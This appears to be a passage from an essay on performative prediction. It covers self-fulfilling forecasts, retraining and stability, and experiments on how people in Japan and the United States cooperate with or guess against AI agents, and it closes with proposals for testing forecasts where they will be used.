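There can also be more than one correct public forecast. Suppose 20% of people always join a project, 20% never join, and the other 60% join if the announced forecast is at least 50%.

| Announced forecast | Share who join |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20% |
| 50% or more | 80% |

A forecast that 20% of people will join comes true, and so does a forecast that 80% will. Because both are exactly right, the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them, yet the choice helps determine how many people join and what they earn. If joining pays 10 when a randomly chosen partner also joins and 0 otherwise, and staying out pays 5, people earn 4.4 on average after the lower forecast and 7.4 after the higher one.

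Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if all players keep choosing their best response to a shared, calibrated forecast, the overall pattern of play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria. Coordination games have several equilibria, so repeated forecasting still leaves a choice among possible outcomes.

The higher forecast comes true only if enough people believe it. Suppose those among the 60% who don't believe it expect the project to fail. If only two-fifths of the 60% believe a forecast of 80%, 44% of people join, and no forecast of 50% or more can come true. Those who believed it earn 4.4 on average by joining, but would have earned 5 by staying out. Palacio-Vera likewise concludes that when people do what they expect others to do, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. If everyone fully believes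 the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not.

An announced forecast could even create a difference between countries. If people in two countries react as in the table, and a model announces 80% in one and 20% in the other because of a stereotype in its training data, both forecasts come true. An evaluator would conclude that the model had perfectly predicted a cultural difference of 60 points, although the announcements caused it.

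When people want to avoid one another, there may be no single forecast that would come true. Suppose 20% of drivers always take a road, 20% never do, and 60% take it only if the forecast share of drivers using it is below 50%. Then 80% use it after a low forecast and 20% after a high one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can deal with such thresholds by randomising. Here the forecaster could announce 49% half the time and 50% the other half. Average use would be 50%, so an evaluator who grouped similar forecasts together would call them well calibrated, even though each forecast would be wrong by about 30 points.

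### Learning from data that the forecast has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to the study of such effects in machine learning. Its first example is a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. As this example shows, a forecast can affect the outcome even when the people concerned don't hear it.

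Developers often retrain a model when its predictions stop matching the data. Suppose they first announce 40% in the joining example. Only 20% join, so the retrained model predicts 20%, and its forecasts come true from then on. If they first announce 55%, 80% join, and the retrained model keeps predicting 80%. In the road example, retraining would never produce a stable forecast, because a forecast of 80% leads to 20% and a forecast of 20% leads to 80%.

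Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if its use produces data that no other model would predict better. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the data react only weakly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also becomes stable. But stability only means that the model fits the situation it has helped to create, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber.

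A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A formula from Perdomo and colleagues shows why performative optimality can be a bad target for forecasts about different populations. Suppose that 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B would join if no forecast were announced, and that announcing one moves each share by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. The last column shows the forecast's score against each person's choice, counted as 1 for joining and 0 for staying out.

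| Announced for A and B | Result in A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The second forecast is stable and exactly right about both shares. The third exaggerates the difference between the countries but has the lowest error, because it pushes people within each country towards the same choice, which makes individuals easier to predict. It also widens the real difference from 40 points to about 53. A developer who selected models by this score would favour models that exaggerate the difference.

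Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means predicting people better under current conditions, from *steering*, which means changing their behaviour so that it is easier to predict. Either could cause prediction error to fall.

### Guessing against machines

People may change their behaviour just because they know their opponent is a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with 72 students in April 2024. The students played the guessing game in groups of three, with *p* = 2/3 and a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, without seeing any results in between.

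The mean guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7 points. The share choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, which accounts for much of the fall in the mean.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. The second reason is surprising, because the three players would share the prize equally whichever number they all chose.

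Both models had actually chosen 50. If we assume the students made the best guess given their expectations, their mean of 29 against other students implies they expected those students to average about 51, and their mean of 23 against the models implies they expected the models to average about 40. So they underestimated how deeply other students reasoned and overestimated how deeply the models did. This is only a rough estimate, because in a two-player version fewer than a quarter of the students made choices consistent with their stated predictions. The mistake about the models did not stop them from winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

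Some of the fall may come from practice, because everyone faced the students first. In one of the four sessions, participants played the version used for the comparison before any other game. Without that session, the difference in means shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, remains, but the evidence for it is also weaker.

The models were already old at the time, and people may expect something different from the models of late 2026. The reaction also depends on the game, since people barely changed their strategies when models entered the Colonel Blotto tournaments. Still, using the human data to forecast guesses against these models would have given a mean 6 points too high and far too few zeros.

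### Cooperating with machines in Japan and the United States

Reactions to machines may also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited online in Japan in 2021 with 604 people from an earlier American experiment. Each participant played a single game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, with a person or an "AI agent".

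In this trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can give each player 70 points or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
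| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The largest difference is among second players, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Americans were less than half as likely to reward that trust when it came from an AI agent. Pessimism about the AI can't explain this, because the AI had already cooperated. Japanese participants who took advantage of a cooperative AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference between the countries, although they had no hypothesis about emotions beforehand.

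Data on people playing people would have ranked the two countries incorrectly for cooperation with AI agents. Second players cooperated with other people slightly more often in the United States than in Japan, although the difference was not statistically significant. With AI agents, they cooperated 22 percentage points more often in Japan.

The error would also lead to a bad decision. A first player who cares only about points should trust if the second player is more than 3/7 (about 43%) likely to cooperate. An AI system that relied on the human data would trust people in both countries. This would be the right choice in Japan, but in the United States it would earn about 24 points on average instead of a guaranteed 30.

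The evidence for a national difference is strongest in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap between cooperation with people and with AI did not differ significantly between the countries, at least among players who expected their partner to cooperate. The Japanese second players also cooperated 10 points less with AI than with people. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. The two datasets come from different years, so attitudes to AI may have changed in between.

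De Melo and Terada (2019) report in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* that people cooperated less with machines than with humans, and that the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face reduced this bias in both Japan and the United States. A forecaster may therefore need to know what the machine looks like as well as where the player lives.

None of this directly measures how people treat language models. The AI agent in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role, and participants knew only that its developers wanted it to consider outcomes as people do. Karpus conjectures in LMU's *Philosophy*, a university press release, that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before they become normal in Berlin, London or New York. That conjecture goes well beyond the experiment, in which online workers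 in two countries played two games for small stakes.

People seem to apply different social norms to language models than to other people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge how money should be shared, and paid them for matching the most common judgement. Participants considered splits of money less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf. They also thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than one from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people demanded more in the ultimatum game when a language model made the offer. A model that used data on offers made by people to work out the lowest acceptable offer could therefore offer too little.

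### Testing forecasts where they will be used

Developers should test a forecast with people who face the same kind of partner that users will face. For an AI system that negotiates with customers, the test should have customers negotiate with that system and know as much about it as they would in real use. Half of the participants should meet the AI first and the other half a person first, to avoid the problem with practice in the guessing-game experiment. Developers who compare countries should also collect the data from each at the same time.

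Tests should also separate three uses of a forecast. Researchers could randomly assign groups to the following conditions.

- **Private.** The researchers record the forecast, but nobody announces it or acts on it.
- **Acted on.** The system uses the forecast to choose its action, without telling participants what it predicts.
- **Announced.** Participants see the forecast before they choose.

The first group tests whether the model can predict what people would do without the forecast's influence. Comparing that group with the other two shows how much the forecast changes people's behaviour. In the election example, a forecast of 52% is correct in the private condition but wrong in the announced one, where the correct answer is 54%.

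Researchers can't learn from a single announcement how people would have reacted to a different one. They would need to show different forecasts to different groups, preferably without deceiving anyone. In the Brown stag hunt, for instance, one session settled mostly on stag and another mostly on hare, so researchers could truthfully tell some new groups about the first session and others about the second. If each group then followed the session it had heard about, the researchers would know that an announcement can determine which outcome a group reaches.

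Even a consistent bias is hard to interpret when someone acts on a forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that the most accurate forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly how a decision-maker will react, but may be biased if the reaction is uncertain. Developers should therefore record which forecasts people saw, what the system did and whether people knew they were facing an AI. Without those records, developers retraining the model could mistake a reaction to the system for a lasting trait of the population.

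When several forecasts would each come true if announced, developers need another basis for choosing between them, such as people's average earnings or the risk to those who join a project that then fails. Checking calibration separately in each country wouldn't help them choose, because forecasts of 20% and 80% would both pass.

The line between private and public forecasts is also less clear for a chatbot with many users. If thousands of a bank's customers ask the same model whether others are likely to withdraw their money, they will probably get similar answers. Together, those private answers work like a public announcement. A test with one user at a time would miss their combined effect on the bank, because each answer affects only one customer's decision.
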